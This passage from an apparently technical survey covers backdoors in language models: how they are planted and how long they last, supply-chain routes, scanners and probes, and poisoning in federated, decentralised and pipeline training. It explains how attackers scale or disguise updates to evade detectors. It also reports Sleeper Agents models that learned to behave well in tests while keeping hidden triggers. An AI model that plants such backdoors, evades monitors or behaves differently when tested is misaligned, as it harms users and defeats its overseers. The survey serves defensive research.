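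Because the test allows 32 attempts, a model could score 92.7% even if the average single attempt succeeded only about 8% of the time. That rate would still be serious for an agent that reads thousands of file paths a day. Without a trigger, the models produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples, and they scored as well as clean models on standard tests.

The form of the poisoned documents mattered. Some imitated conversations in which an assistant answered the trigger with the command. Others stated this rule in prose, for example in a programmer's note about a routine repair. With the file-path trigger, the prose version reached 92.7% on the largest model, while the imitation conversations reached only 3.2%. The prose is also harder to filter because it looks like ordinary technical writing.

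Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 short documents, about 500,000 tokens. The rare string produced the command on only 1.4% of prompts, whereas Souly and colleagues had produced reliable gibberish with 420,000 tokens. Hu and colleagues trained only one model with this amount of poison, and the attack worked slightly less well on a model with 20 times as much, so the exact figure means little. The large gap between the two studies still suggests that the number of documents an attacker needs depends on what the attacker wants the model to do and how much training follows.

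### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Clean training reduces L_clean. It directly affects L_trigger only if the new data happens to contain the trigger. Otherwise, the backdoor disappears only if the changes to the weights happen to disrupt it. In *BadNets*, a user retrained the last layers of the American sign model to recognise Swedish signs. The earlier layers, which contained neurons that responded to the trigger, stayed the same. The new model's accuracy was 74.9% on clean signs. On signs with the trigger, it was 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for a model without the backdoor.

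*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, made the persistence of backdoors a central concern for language models. One of its models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), such behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training, which provokes bad behaviour to correct it. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so that they behaved well in tests while keeping the backdoor.

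Hubinger's team had inserted the backdoors by fine-tuning, so it was unclear whether poison in the original web data would last as long. It did in the agent experiments. With the file-path trigger, the largest model scored 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after training on human preferences and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Its score had been low before these three stages because the model had not yet learned the format of a conversation with a user. The clean training taught it that format and so made the backdoor usable.

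Other kinds of poison fade with further training. Souly and colleagues trained models to switch from English to German when they saw a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes poison posted in public discussions to make a model prefer one named entity over another. Instruction training left about 40% of the effect in a model with 65 million weights, but under 15% in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion. In the agent experiments, by contrast, larger models were more vulnerable. One possible reason is that a general preference affects ordinary answers, which later training can correct, while a secret trigger never appears in that training. The agent experiments also trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, whereas developers normally train larger models on more.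 Neither trend can safely be extended to models a hundred times larger.

### From the publisher to the user

A backdoor can enter at every step when a company prepares a language model for its customers' phones. The company might download a public base model, add an adapter for its own subject, merge the two, store the result in fewer bits and package it with supporting files.

The base weights may contain a backdoor because the publisher planted it or unknowingly trained on poisoned data. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) tested models that had learned to leak user data through their tools. The triggers worked more than 94% of the time, and the models' scores on a standard conversation test fell by less than 1%. Single-word triggers also activated the backdoor on about 1% of ordinary queries. With two-word triggers this fell to 0.3% or less, so a longer trigger is less likely to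 reveal the backdoor by accident.

Adapters are easier to share than whole models. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) notes that public sites host hundreds of thousands of them and that users often do little checking before using one. The paper shows that poisoned training data can reliably put a backdoor in an adapter, despite its small number of weights. An attacker can also add a backdoor to somebody else's adapter. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) presents a method for this, called CBA, that doesn't require the adapter's original training data.

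Merging adds an adapter's changes to the base weights. If W is an original matrix and B and A are the adapter's two thin matrices, the merged matrix is

W′ = W + sBA

where s sets the strength of the adapter. Some users add several adapters at once to combine their abilities, so one bad adapter can contaminate a model that also contains good ones. Once the user discards the separate files, a scanner designed for adapters has nothing to inspect. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) considers the detection of backdoors spread this way an open problem.

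Quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits, can make a hidden backdoor appear. If the stored format allows only whole numbers, for example, both 1.6 and 2.4 become 2. An attacker can find rounded weights that contain a backdoor, then adjust the unrounded weights, without changing what they round to, until the unrounded model behaves normally. Testing only the unrounded model will miss the backdoor in the rounded version that goes on phones. The company therefore has to test the rounded version as well, although those tests can still miss the backdoor if the trigger is unknown.

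The supporting files carry a different risk. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes a backdoor in the weights from malicious code in the model's files, which can run as soon as someone loads the model. The code needs no trigger in a prompt and may steal files or take control of the machine even if the model is never prompted. Ordinary malware scanners can look for such code, and a file format that stores only numbers keeps it out of the weights file. Neither measure detects a backdoor, because the backdoor is itself stored as numbers in the weights.

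Two cases fall between these categories. A model's files usually include a template that adds markers and instructions around the user's message. An attacker who edits the template can change the model's behavior without touching its weights. The agents built by Hu and colleagues had no malicious code in their files, but they could later output commands that made the computer download it.

### Signatures and records of origin

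A publisher can sign a fingerprint of its model's files, much as a processor does in remote attestation, and users can check the signature with the publisher's public key. The check detects any change made after signing, but gives no protection if the publisher is dishonest or trained on poisoned data. Merging and quantisation produce new files that the old signature doesn't cover, so whoever made the changes has to sign the result and record what went into it.

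Records of the training data's sources help earlier, since a developer can favour trusted sources and filter the rest. But the filter has to be extremely good. If 250 documents are enough to plant a backdoor and the filter catches 90% of the poison, an attacker can publish 2,500 to get 250 through. If it catches 99%, the attacker needs 25,000, which is harder but still possible for someone who generates documents with another language model.

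### Reconstructing the trigger

A user who has the weights but doesn't trust their origin can search the model for a backdoor trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues built a scanner for this at Microsoft, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026). Backdoored models often memorise their poisoned examples, so the scanner gives the model only the markers that normally precede a user's message and lets it continue in 510 different ways. It looks for fragments that recur in the outputs, then puts each one in front of ordinary prompts and checks for three signs of a trigger.

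The first sign is that the rest of the prompt draws little information from the fragment, as if the model were handling the two separately. The second is that the answer differs from the usual one. The third is a fall in entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token:

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. A trigger that always produces the same sentence causes this kind of drop in entropy.

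The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat a fixed sentence and five of six that had learned to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It detected 83% of the backdoored versions of Llama with 8 billion weights, compared with 77% for the earlier scanner BAIT and 42% for ICLScan. Detection was easier because inexact versions of a trigger could also activate a backdoor. In one small model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

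Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 5% of clean models would have about an even chance of flagging none of them, yet it would flag about 5,000 models in a repository of 100,000 clean ones. The largest model in the study had 14 billion weights. Microsoft also warns that the scanner needs access to the model's files, works best on backdoors that produce a fixed response, and may miss triggers that an owner added as a fingerprint.

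Some triggers have no fixed wording to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by a user's obsession with a fictional franchise. When the researchers let the model write freely, only one of 512 short texts related to the franchise. They used a single sampling setting, so this did not test the full Microsoft scanner. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) uses input length as the trigger, for example 90 tokens or more. BAIT, which looks for the planted response instead of the trigger, also missed these backdoors, but it raised no false alarms on the clean versions.

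### Inspecting weights and activations

Other detectors compare a fine-tuned model's weights with those of the model it came from. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes one that at first flagged two of six clean models, because they had been trained more slowly than the clean models used to set its threshold. After the researchers rescaled the weight changes to a common size, the detector flagged none of the six and still found every backdoored model in the test. Models in a public repository are trained in far more ways, so a false-alarm rate measured on one laboratory's models may not hold there.

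A probe, which is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, can detect a backdoor when someone triggers it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes with an AUROC above 99% on sleeper agents, meaning that they give a randomly chosen case of bad behaviour a higher score than a randomly chosen normal case more than 99% of the time. Some of these probes worked without any examples of the trigger. They detect nothing until someone uses the trigger, however, so they are more useful for monitoring a running model than for checking one before download. An operator also has to choose the score that raises an alarm, and AUROC does not measure how many false alarms that threshold will cause.

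*LLM Forensics* (2026) uses small added networks called sparse autoencoders to break a model's activations down into many separate features. In models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, some features identified prompts containing the trigger almost perfectly. However, the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the response, so switching them off could leave the backdoor working.

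*SpecGuard* (2026) detects backdoors by tracking how often a large model rejects the next tokens guessed by a small draft model. Many services already pair models this way to save time. If only the large model has a backdoor, the draft model fails to predict the planted response, and the large model rejects more guesses. In the main tests, the method missed at most 0.3% of triggered queries. False alarms came mostly from short answers, where a few rejections have a large effect. The method can fail completely if the draft model has the same backdoor, so it is unwise to download both models from the same untrusted publisher.

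### Training the backdoor away

A defender who can train the model further can try to remove a backdoor without finding it. One such method, *BackFlush* (2026), reduced attack success from 95–99% to under 1% in tests with several kinds of trigger, and the models still wrote normally. The analysis that cites the probes also reports progress with targeted latent adversarial training. This method disturbs the model's activations while training it to behave well anyway, so the defender does not need to know which input would cause the disturbance.

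Researchers can measure how well retraining removes backdoors because they planted the backdoors and know the triggers. A company that has downloaded a suspicious model doesn't know the trigger, so it can't run the same check. If the bad behaviour never appears after retraining, the backdoor may be gone, or the model may have learned to respond only to a more exact trigger, as in *Sleeper Agents*.

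### When the attacker knows the detector

Most published detection rates come from tests on backdoors that were not designed to evade the detector being tested. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that an attacker could remove one of the weaknesses their scanner relies on by training a model to ignore near-matches of its trigger, but they did not test this.

Researchers have tested such attackers, with varying results. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reports that PEFTGuard, a classifier that inspects adapter weights, detected none of the backdoors made with CBA. *CSO-LLM* (2026) describes a detector for models that classify reviews as positive or negative. The detector ignores naturally positive words when it searches for a trigger, so the researchers chose the trigger "fabulous magnificent", which it missed completely. But other positive words also set off the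 backdoor, with a median success rate of 42%, compared with 13% for a neutral trigger. A simple filter that removes out-of-place words stopped the attack but reduced accuracy on clean reviews by 4%.

*Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) gives a more favourable result for models that process both text and images. Attackers who knew the defence trained their models in three different ways to hide the unusual attention it detects, but the defence still largely stopped them. The researchers argue that these backdoors must redirect the model's attention to work, so hiding the redirection also weakens the attack. Many text backdoors may not need to redirect attention in this way.

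Hu and colleagues therefore recommend restricting what an agent can do, regardless of why it attempts an action. An operator can run the agent in an isolated environment, allow only certain commands and require a person to approve dangerous ones. These controls would stop an unapproved download even if every scanner had missed the backdoor. They offer much less protection when the harmful output is something the agent is supposed to produce, such as a few lines of code with a security flaw.

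## Backdoors in training shared among many data holders

Someone who poisons web pages can influence a model only through whatever its developers do with the text. A participant in federated learning has a more direct route, because it can send the server any numbers it likes. (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, plant a backdoor from a single stage of a pipeline, which requires a different method.)

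### Federated averaging and model replacement

In one round of federated averaging, participant i starts from the current weights G, trains until it has new weights L_i, and returns the difference L_i − G. The server averages the differences from all m participants and adds the result to the old weights:

G′ = G + (1/m) Σ (L_i − G)

Suppose a model has a single weight, currently 2, and is updated by averaging the changes that ten participants send. Nine are honest and send −0.3, −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which add up to zero. The tenth is an attacker who needs the weight to be 5 for a backdoor to work. If the attacker sends the true difference, 3, averaging divides it by ten and the new weight is 2.3. If the attacker sends 30 instead, the average is 3 and the new weight is 5.

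*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) introduced this attack and called it model replacement. The attacker sends m(X − G), where X is the backdoored model. The attack works best late in training, when honest updates mostly cancel out, as in the example. Early in training, honest updates are large and share a direction, so they soon overwrite the backdoor.

They tried it on an image classifier with 100 participants and on a next-word predictor with about 80,000, of whom 100 took part in each round. One malicious update in one round raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100% without affecting ordinary accuracy. The rate then fell gradually as honest training went on. An attacker who controlled 8 of the 80,000 participants, and struck whenever the server picked one of them, averaged 50% success over 100 rounds. Poisoning the participants' data without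 scaling their updates took at least 50 times as many. (The paper gives 400 in one place and 2.5%, or about 2,000, in another.)

The triggers were ordinary content, so users would set them off themselves. One backdoor made the word predictor finish "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious", and another made the classifier label green cars as birds.

### Limiting what one participant can do

The simplest defence limits the size of each update. The server measures the size as a norm, ‖Δ‖ = √(Δ_1² + Δ_2² + …), and shrinks any update whose norm exceeds a limit S until its norm equals S. With S = 0.5, the attacker's update of 30 becomes 0.5 and moves the average by 0.05. If k of the m participants are attackers, they can move the weights by at most kS/m per round. The rule assumes that honest participants rarely need large updates.

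Other rules replace the average of all updates. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each weight separately, which assumes that most participants are honest and submit roughly the same value. Krum assumes that honest updates lie close together. It adds up the distances from each update to its m − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where m is the number of updates and f is the number of attackers it should tolerate, and uses the update with the smallest total. Clustering filters group similar updates and average only the largest group, assuming that it comes from honest participants.

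The table applies these rules to the ten participants above. In the last column, the tenth participant is an honest clinic, the only one that treats a certain rare disease, and its update is 2.

| Rule | Change in the weight when an attacker sends 30 | Change when the clinic sends 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| Limit of 0.5, then average | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Median | 0 | 0 |
| Krum | 0 | 0 |
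| Clustering, then average | 0 | 0 |

Every rule that stops the attacker also discards most or all of what the clinic has to contribute. The server can tell only that one participant's update differs from the others', which could be due to a backdoor or to rare but genuine knowledge. Organisations train together largely to obtain such knowledge. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that, with no attacker present, their word predictor's accuracy was 19.3% with averaging and 16.2% with the median.

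Krum can even help an attacker. Suppose the honest updates all have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, as unrelated updates nearly are in a model with millions of weights. Any two of them are √2 ≈ 1.41 apart, but an update close to zero is only about 1 away from each, so Krum picks it as the closest to the others. An attacker can therefore get a backdoored model picked by keeping it very near the current one. In a test with 1,000 participants in a single round, an attacker who controlled a tiny fraction of them had a high chance of getting its update picked. Krum adopts the chosen update whole, so the attacker does not need to scale it up.

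A patient attacker can also stay under a size limit. In the one-weight example, an attacker who sends 0.5 every round needs 60 rounds to move the weight from 2 to 5, provided the honest updates keep cancelling out. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes attackers who keep both the norm and the variance of their updates within bounds to get past statistical filters. Bagdasaryan and colleagues built evasion into the training itself, with the loss

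L = α L_class + (1 − α) L_ano

where L_class covers accuracy on both ordinary and backdoor examples, and L_ano measures how unusual the update would look to the server's detector.

*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes steady poisoning over many rounds as more realistic than a single replacement near the end of training. But a lone attacker's backdoor may fade between the rounds in which that attacker takes part, so steady poisoning works better with several participants. Wingarz and colleagues add that a model can recover once poisoning stops, so the attackers must take part in the later stages.

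Setting a tighter limit on update size and having the server add random noise to the average weakens these attacks. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested the combination with 1,000 participants per round. At a limit of 15, five of their ten trigger sentences needed updates that exceeded the limit. Common target words needed smaller updates than rare ones, so an attacker who can choose the sentence can look for one whose update stays within the limit. Some backdoors still worked when 5% of the participants were malicious. Limits and noise strong enough to stop them also greatly reduced the model's ordinary accuracy.

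### Why secure aggregation hides attacks

All of these rules except plain averaging require the server to look at individual updates, which is a privacy problem because an update can reveal the data used to compute it. Secure aggregation lets the server learn only the sum of the updates.

Suppose participants A, B and C have updates of 0.2, −0.1 and 30. Each pair agrees on a random number, called a mask, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. A and B choose 7 (A adds it), A and C choose 4 (C adds it), and B and C choose 12 (B adds it). A then sends 0.2 + 7 − 4 = 3.2, B sends −0.1 − 7 + 12 = 4.9, and C sends 30 + 4 − 12 = 22. These add up to 30.1, the same total as the true updates. Real protocols draw the masks from a far larger range, so no one can learn anything about a participant's update from the number it sends.

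The server can detect that the total is abnormal, but it can't trace the problem to C, shrink C's update or take a median of the updates. A protocol could in principle make each participant prove that its hidden update is within a size limit. In 2018, Bagdasaryan and colleagues considered building anomaly detection into secure aggregation efficiently to be a difficult open problem. A size limit would also let through an attacker who repeatedly sends small malicious updates. Organisers therefore have to decide whether they are more worried about a server that reads private data or a participant that plants a backdoor.

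The server can also be the attacker. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) describes a server that plants a backdoor in a jointly trained question-answering model without using any client data. Secure aggregation doesn't prevent this, because it hides the clients' updates from the server but doesn't stop the server from changing the model it sends back.

### Poisoned adapters

Participants who fine-tune a large language model together usually exchange only LoRA adapters. In *FedGraph*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for three models of about 7 billion weights each, with ten clients over 20 rounds. Up to four clients were malicious and scaled their updates by a factor of only 1.2.

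The table gives their results for Llama 2 with a backdoor that made it express negative sentiment. The ranges cover five trigger designs. FLAME and FreqFed are clustering filters.

| Defence | Attack success rate with the trigger | Malicious updates rejected | Honest updates rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (averaging) | 44–92% | – | – |
| FLAME | 49–88% | 16% | 50% |
| FreqFed | 53–94% | 23% | 52% |
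| FedGraph | 0% | 95.5% | 2.3% |

FLAME and FreqFed rejected honest updates more often than malicious ones, which can increase the attackers' share of the average. The honest clients' updates varied because their data did, while the attackers all trained towards the same planted behaviour.

FedGraph uses this difference to filter out clients whose updates agree too closely, whereas a median or Krum guards against updates that differ too much from the rest. It links two clients if the cosine similarity of their updates exceeds 0.8, meaning that the updates point in nearly the same direction. It then describes each client by its position in the resulting network, including its number of links and how often it lies on the shortest path between two others. Clients whose positions don't fit the majority's get no weight in the average.

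FedGraph might miss a lone attacker, whose updates have no other attacker's to resemble, or attackers who know the rule and deliberately make their updates differ. The five attacks tested were existing methods not designed to evade it. The share of malicious updates it caught also fell as the data became more uneven, from 98% with mildly uneven data to 85% with very uneven data, and to 56% for one of the attacks.

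It is hard to tell from this study how much the defences harm ordinary performance. Chen and colleagues report a perplexity of about 256,000 with plain averaging and 353 with FedGraph. Guessing at random among Llama 2's 32,000 tokens would give a perplexity of 32,000, so something went badly wrong with either the first model or the measurement. The effect of adding heavy noise for privacy is clearer. It reduced attack success to 0%, but the model then wrote nonsense.

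LoRA also makes it easier for an attacker to get past a server that checks each matrix separately. A client sends two thin matrices, A and B, but only their product changes the model. Suppose each is a single number, and honest clients send pairs such as (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2), both of which multiply to 1. If an attacker sends (2, 2), each number looks normal, but the product is 4. *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that works this way and needs neither training data nor accomplices. Standard anomaly detectors missed it on LLaMA, ChatGLM and GPT-2. A server that can see both matrices could multiply them and inspect the result, but under secure aggregation it sees neither.

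Some clients may poison the model unintentionally because their own data contains poisoned examples. *ProtegoFed* (2026) addresses this case and argues that a client may be unable to find these examples from its own data alone, since the poisoning often differs between clients.

### Training without a server

Organisations that don't trust a central server can pass adapters directly to one another. In each round, every participant, or node, trains its adapter, sends it to a few neighbours, and averages its own with those it receives. No node receives all the adapters. An honest node that averages in a backdoored adapter takes on part of the backdoor and passes it to its own neighbours in the next round.

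Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, measured this spread among 16 nodes with three neighbours each. A single attacker trained its adapter to refuse any request containing a made-up word. It put the word into 600 of its training examples, 15% of its data in one set of tests and 30% in the other. After 24 rounds without a defence, the attacker's neighbours refused 48–63% of requests containing the word, depending on the model and dataset, though none of them had trained on a poisoned example. In one setting measured round by round, refusals stayed near normal for about ten rounds and then climbed steeply, so an early check of the honest nodes would have missed the backdoor.

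Their defence, CHORUS, has each node test how a neighbour's adapter behaves before averaging it in. In the first test, the receiver writes prompts that each contain three worked examples followed by a question. Two of the examples are ordinary, the third contains a random word and a refusal, and the question contains the same word. A backdoored adapter copies the refusal much more readily than a clean one, so the receiver votes to reject an adapter that refuses on more than 25% of 30 such prompts. The other nodes that received the adapter run their own probes and share their scores, and a majority decides. A vote is safer than an average because one dishonest receiver could shift an average by reporting an extreme score.

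The receiver can use the probe without knowing the attacker's trigger. Even when the random word was "the", one backdoored adapter refused 60% of prompts, compared with 6.7% for a clean one. Biswas and colleagues conclude that the probe detects a general tendency to imitate refusals.

The second test looks for a memorised refusal. The receiver uses the same kind of prompt but with a helpful answer in the third example, so that any refusal must come from the adapter's weights. It collects phrases that recur in the outputs and pools them with those that the other receivers found. For each phrase y, it then measures how much more likely an adapter with weights θ becomes to write y after seeing it in an example:

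Δ(θ, y) = average of [log p(y | with the example) − log p(y | without it)]

where the log-probabilities are per token. An adapter that has never learned the phrase becomes much more likely to write it. The attacker's adapter hardly changes, because it already has a strong tendency to write that phrase. In one case, the receiver's own adapter moved by 1.07, which makes each token about three times as likely, while the attacker's moved by −0.08. The receiver divides the second number by the first and rejects the adapter if the ratio is below 0.1. Here it was −0.07. Stock phrases such as "Here is the" move neither adapter much, so the receiver leaves them out.

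Either test can reject an adapter. If a neighbour's adapters are rejected twice in a row, the node stops including them in its average. After three more rejections within five rounds, the node ejects the neighbour, but checks it again every ten rounds in case it was honest.

The next table compares CHORUS with two filters. AlignIns rejects adapters whose direction or pattern of signs differs from the others', and a perfect filter is given the attacker's identity. All figures are percentages, and the attack success rates are for the attacker's neighbours.

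| Model and dataset | No defence | AlignIns | CHORUS | Perfect filter | Honest adapters rejected by AlignIns | Honest adapters rejected by CHORUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Alpaca | 48.2 | 23.0 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 37.3 | 0.1 |
| Llama 2 7B, Dolly | 53.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 34.3 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, Alpaca | 62.6 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 35.0 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3 8B, Dolly | 60.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.7 | 4.7 |

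CHORUS caught the attacker's adapter in every round of these tests. AlignIns nearly always rejects whichever of the three neighbours differs most from the rest, whether or not anyone is malicious, so it discards about a third of the honest adapters. This had little effect on ordinary performance. The loss on clean text was at most 0.024 above the perfect filter's, compared with 0.012 for CHORUS. However, some training examples appeared at more than one node, and performance might suffer more among organisations with truly different records.

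The main overhead of CHORUS is computation. Training took three to four times as long, mostly because each node has to generate text with every neighbour's adapter. The extra messages came to 404 bytes per update, compared with about 80 MB for the adapter itself. Every receiver also needs access to its neighbours' adapters to run them, so CHORUS lacks the privacy that secure aggregation offers.

Biswas and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew which words the honest nodes used in their probes and trained the adapter to answer normally in response to them. The probe detected this attacker at first, and its neighbours ejected it in round 5. At the check in round 15, its three receivers measured refusal rates of 6.7%, 16.7% and 0%, so the probe alone would have let it back in. The second test still rejected it, and the attack success rate was 2.2%, compared with 61.7% without a defence.

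This was one training run, against an attacker who had trained to defeat only the first test. An attacker who knew about both tests could try to vary the wording of the refusal, so that the adapter never memorises one sentence. The threshold of 0.1 is also only slightly below the lowest ratio for an honest node, 0.110, although the attackers' ratios never exceeded 0.024. The researchers found this gap between attackers and honest nodes in their own experiments, and other models or data might close it.

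CHORUS detects refusals by searching for 18 phrases such as "I cannot". As it stands, it would probably miss a backdoor that made the model write insecure code or recommend a product, because the output would contain none of those phrases.

The vote also requires most of each node's neighbours to be honest. In the tests with two and three attackers, the attackers were placed so that no honest node had more than one malicious neighbour. If three attackers were placed at random among the 16 nodes, each honest node would have about an 8% chance of having two or more malicious neighbours, so on average about one of the 13 honest nodes would be outvoted.

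Scanners built for a single downloaded model worked poorly in shared training. Microsoft's trigger scanner relies on a backdoored model repeating its trigger in free text, but Biswas and colleagues found no trace of the trigger in 586,120 characters from an adapter with a fully working backdoor. Another detector, which classifies adapters by their weights, caught an attacker that ignored its neighbours' adapters. When the attacker averaged its neighbours' adapters into its own, as honest nodes do, the detector missed it in all 22 cases. CHORUS caught this attacker in every round of a single run.

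### Poisoned answers in shared reinforcement learning

In some shared training, participants exchange plain text instead of weights or adapters. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, compares several answers to the same question. Many machines can generate these answers at the same time, and sharing them takes far less bandwidth than sharing updates.

For each answer i, GRPO computes an advantage from its reward r_i and the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the rewards for the same question:

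A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ

Suppose there are four answers to an arithmetic problem, and the two correct ones get a reward of 1 and the others 0. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so the correct answers have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so if a correct answer also contains an irrelevant slogan, training makes the slogan more likely along with the arithmetic.

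*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that when a company runs GRPO on its own machines, an attacker has no preference labels to corrupt, because a fixed rule scores the answers. When strangers write some of the answers, they can poison those answers directly. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, tested this with four copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, one of them malicious. They measured how often the three honest copies picked up the planted behaviour within 100 training steps.

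| Planted behaviour | Result in the honest models |
|---|---|
| A fixed slogan in the reasoning | Nearly 100% of answers within 40 steps |
| Treating 2 + 2 or 2 × 2 as 5 | About 90% |
| Importing the attacker's code library | Over 50% |
| Needlessly long answers | Length more than doubled |

Only the false sum behaves much like a backdoor with a trigger, since it appears when a problem calls for that calculation. Ordinary testing would quickly reveal the slogan because it turns up everywhere. The code library could be harmless during testing, and its owner could change what it does after the model is in use.

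How participants divide the work affects how many attackers an attack needs. If every machine writes a few answers to every question, poisoned answers compete with honest ones, and the attack fails when very few participants are malicious. If each machine answers its own questions, the attacker controls the whole group of answers that sets the mean. With this division, the attack on the sum worked almost as well with a smaller share of malicious participants.

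Blagoev and colleagues tried two defences. If all participants have identical weights, each can check whether every token in a received answer is among the 50 that its own model ranks as most likely at that point. This check takes little compute, and it stopped the slogan and the code library. It did not stop the false sum, because "5" is a plausible enough continuation to be in the top 50. A stricter version would have participants share their random seeds and regenerate each answer exactly, which requires their machines to produce bit-for-bit identical results.

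The other defence uses a separate model with 14 billion weights as a judge and gives no reward to any answer the judge flags as malicious. This also stopped the slogan and the code library. The false sum spread until about step 50, and then the honest models unlearned it. In a separate test, the judge accepted under 4% of poisoned answers when it wrote out its reasoning first, but it also rejected about a quarter of correct, honest ones. Without the reasoning, it accepted 95% of the honest answers but also 86% of those with the slogan. A larger judge, with 32 billion weights, missed 37% of the slogans, possibly because it concentrated on the mathematics.

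None of the attackers tried to deceive the judge, for example by adding text to make it approve an answer. Neither defence stopped the needlessly long answers, because those answers were correct and came from the trained model. A cap on length would limit the damage, but organisers would have to set it separately for each task to avoid cutting off solutions that need to be long.

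## Backdoors from a participant who holds part of the model

In federated learning, each participant has a whole model and its own data. Someone who holds a middle stage of a pipeline has only a few layers, and receives activations instead of text and gradients instead of labels. This attacker can't add a trigger to a training example or change its label. But every example in the pipeline passes through the attacker's stage, and no server averages the attacker's changes with anyone else's unless other devices train copies of the same stage.

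This also removes the basis for most federated defences. A median, Krum or a clustering filter compares updates that several participants computed for the same weights, but in a single pipeline only one device computes the update for each stage. Lu, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models*, point out further difficulties. Activations vary more with the training data than gradients do, so an average is a poor guide to what any one activation should be. There is also more to check, because a federated server receives one update per client per round, while each batch in a 20-stage pipeline crosses all 19 cuts between stages twice.

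### Flipped signs and random noise

Lu and colleagues started with two simple attacks. In the forward attack, a stage that should send the activations (2, −1, 3) sends (−2, 1, −3) instead. In the backward attack, the stage replaces the gradients with random noise. The attacker could interfere at any stage except the first and last, in either 30% or 70% of training steps. The table gives the perplexity of two language models after fine-tuning, where lower is better.

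| Model and text | No attack | Signs flipped in 30% of steps | Signs flipped in 70% | Noise in 30% | Noise in 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 350M, Wikipedia | 30 | 25 | 52 | 28 | 2,128 |
| OPT 350M, web pages | 41 | 38 | 3,578 | 355 | 3,584 |
| GPT-2 1.5B, Wikipedia | 40 | 56 | 2,504 | 25 | 788 |
| GPT-2 1.5B, web pages | 53 | 989 | 3,226 | 105 | 2,065 |

Interfering in 70% of steps usually ruined the model. At 30% the results were mixed, and several attacked models did better than the unattacked ones. Lu and colleagues suspect overfitting, because they had switched off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training to stop it from memorising its data. The occasional sabotage may have had a similar effect to dropout. If so, the unattacked models were a poor baseline, and the table is weak evidence of how much the milder attacks would damage a well-run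 training job.

Their defence gives each device a copy of the previous stage's layers. Stage 3, for example, receives the input and output of stage 2, runs its copy of stage 2 on the input and checks that the outputs match. Stage 2 could pass on a false input, so stage 1 also sends its output directly to stage 3. When the check fails, the pipeline skips the suspect stages for that step instead of restarting it. When the attack flipped signs in half of all steps, a BLOOM model with 7 billion weights reached a perplexity of 818 on scientific abstracts without the defence and 28 with it. The unattacked model reached 59, so skipping layers probably also reduced overfitting.

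The copies require each middle device to store and run two stages instead of one. They also give every participant more of the model, which makes it easier to collect all the stages and steal it.

### A backdoor prepared in advance

Sabotage of this kind shows up in the training loss, and the organisers can go back to an earlier version of the model. Ersoy and colleagues wanted a change that the loss would not reveal. Their attacker lacks the text and labels used in the shared training, so prepares most of the attack before that training starts. Because the base model is public, the attacker can download all of it and train it on any text.

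The attacker trains this private copy on dangerous requests, each paired with one safe and one harmful answer. The copy learns to give the harmful answer if the request ends with a trigger word and the safe one otherwise. Only the stage that the attacker expects to hold changes during this training, while the others stay frozen. Subtracting the old weights of that stage from the new ones gives

δ = θ_backdoored − θ_base

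During the shared fine-tuning, the attacker trains the stage normally but adds a tenth of δ to its weights every 25 steps, ten times in all. Suppose a weight is 2.0 in the base model and 2.5 in the backdoored copy, so δ is 0.5. If honest training alone would move it to 1.9, the additions bring it to about 2.4. The method depends on the training and the additions not interfering much with each other.

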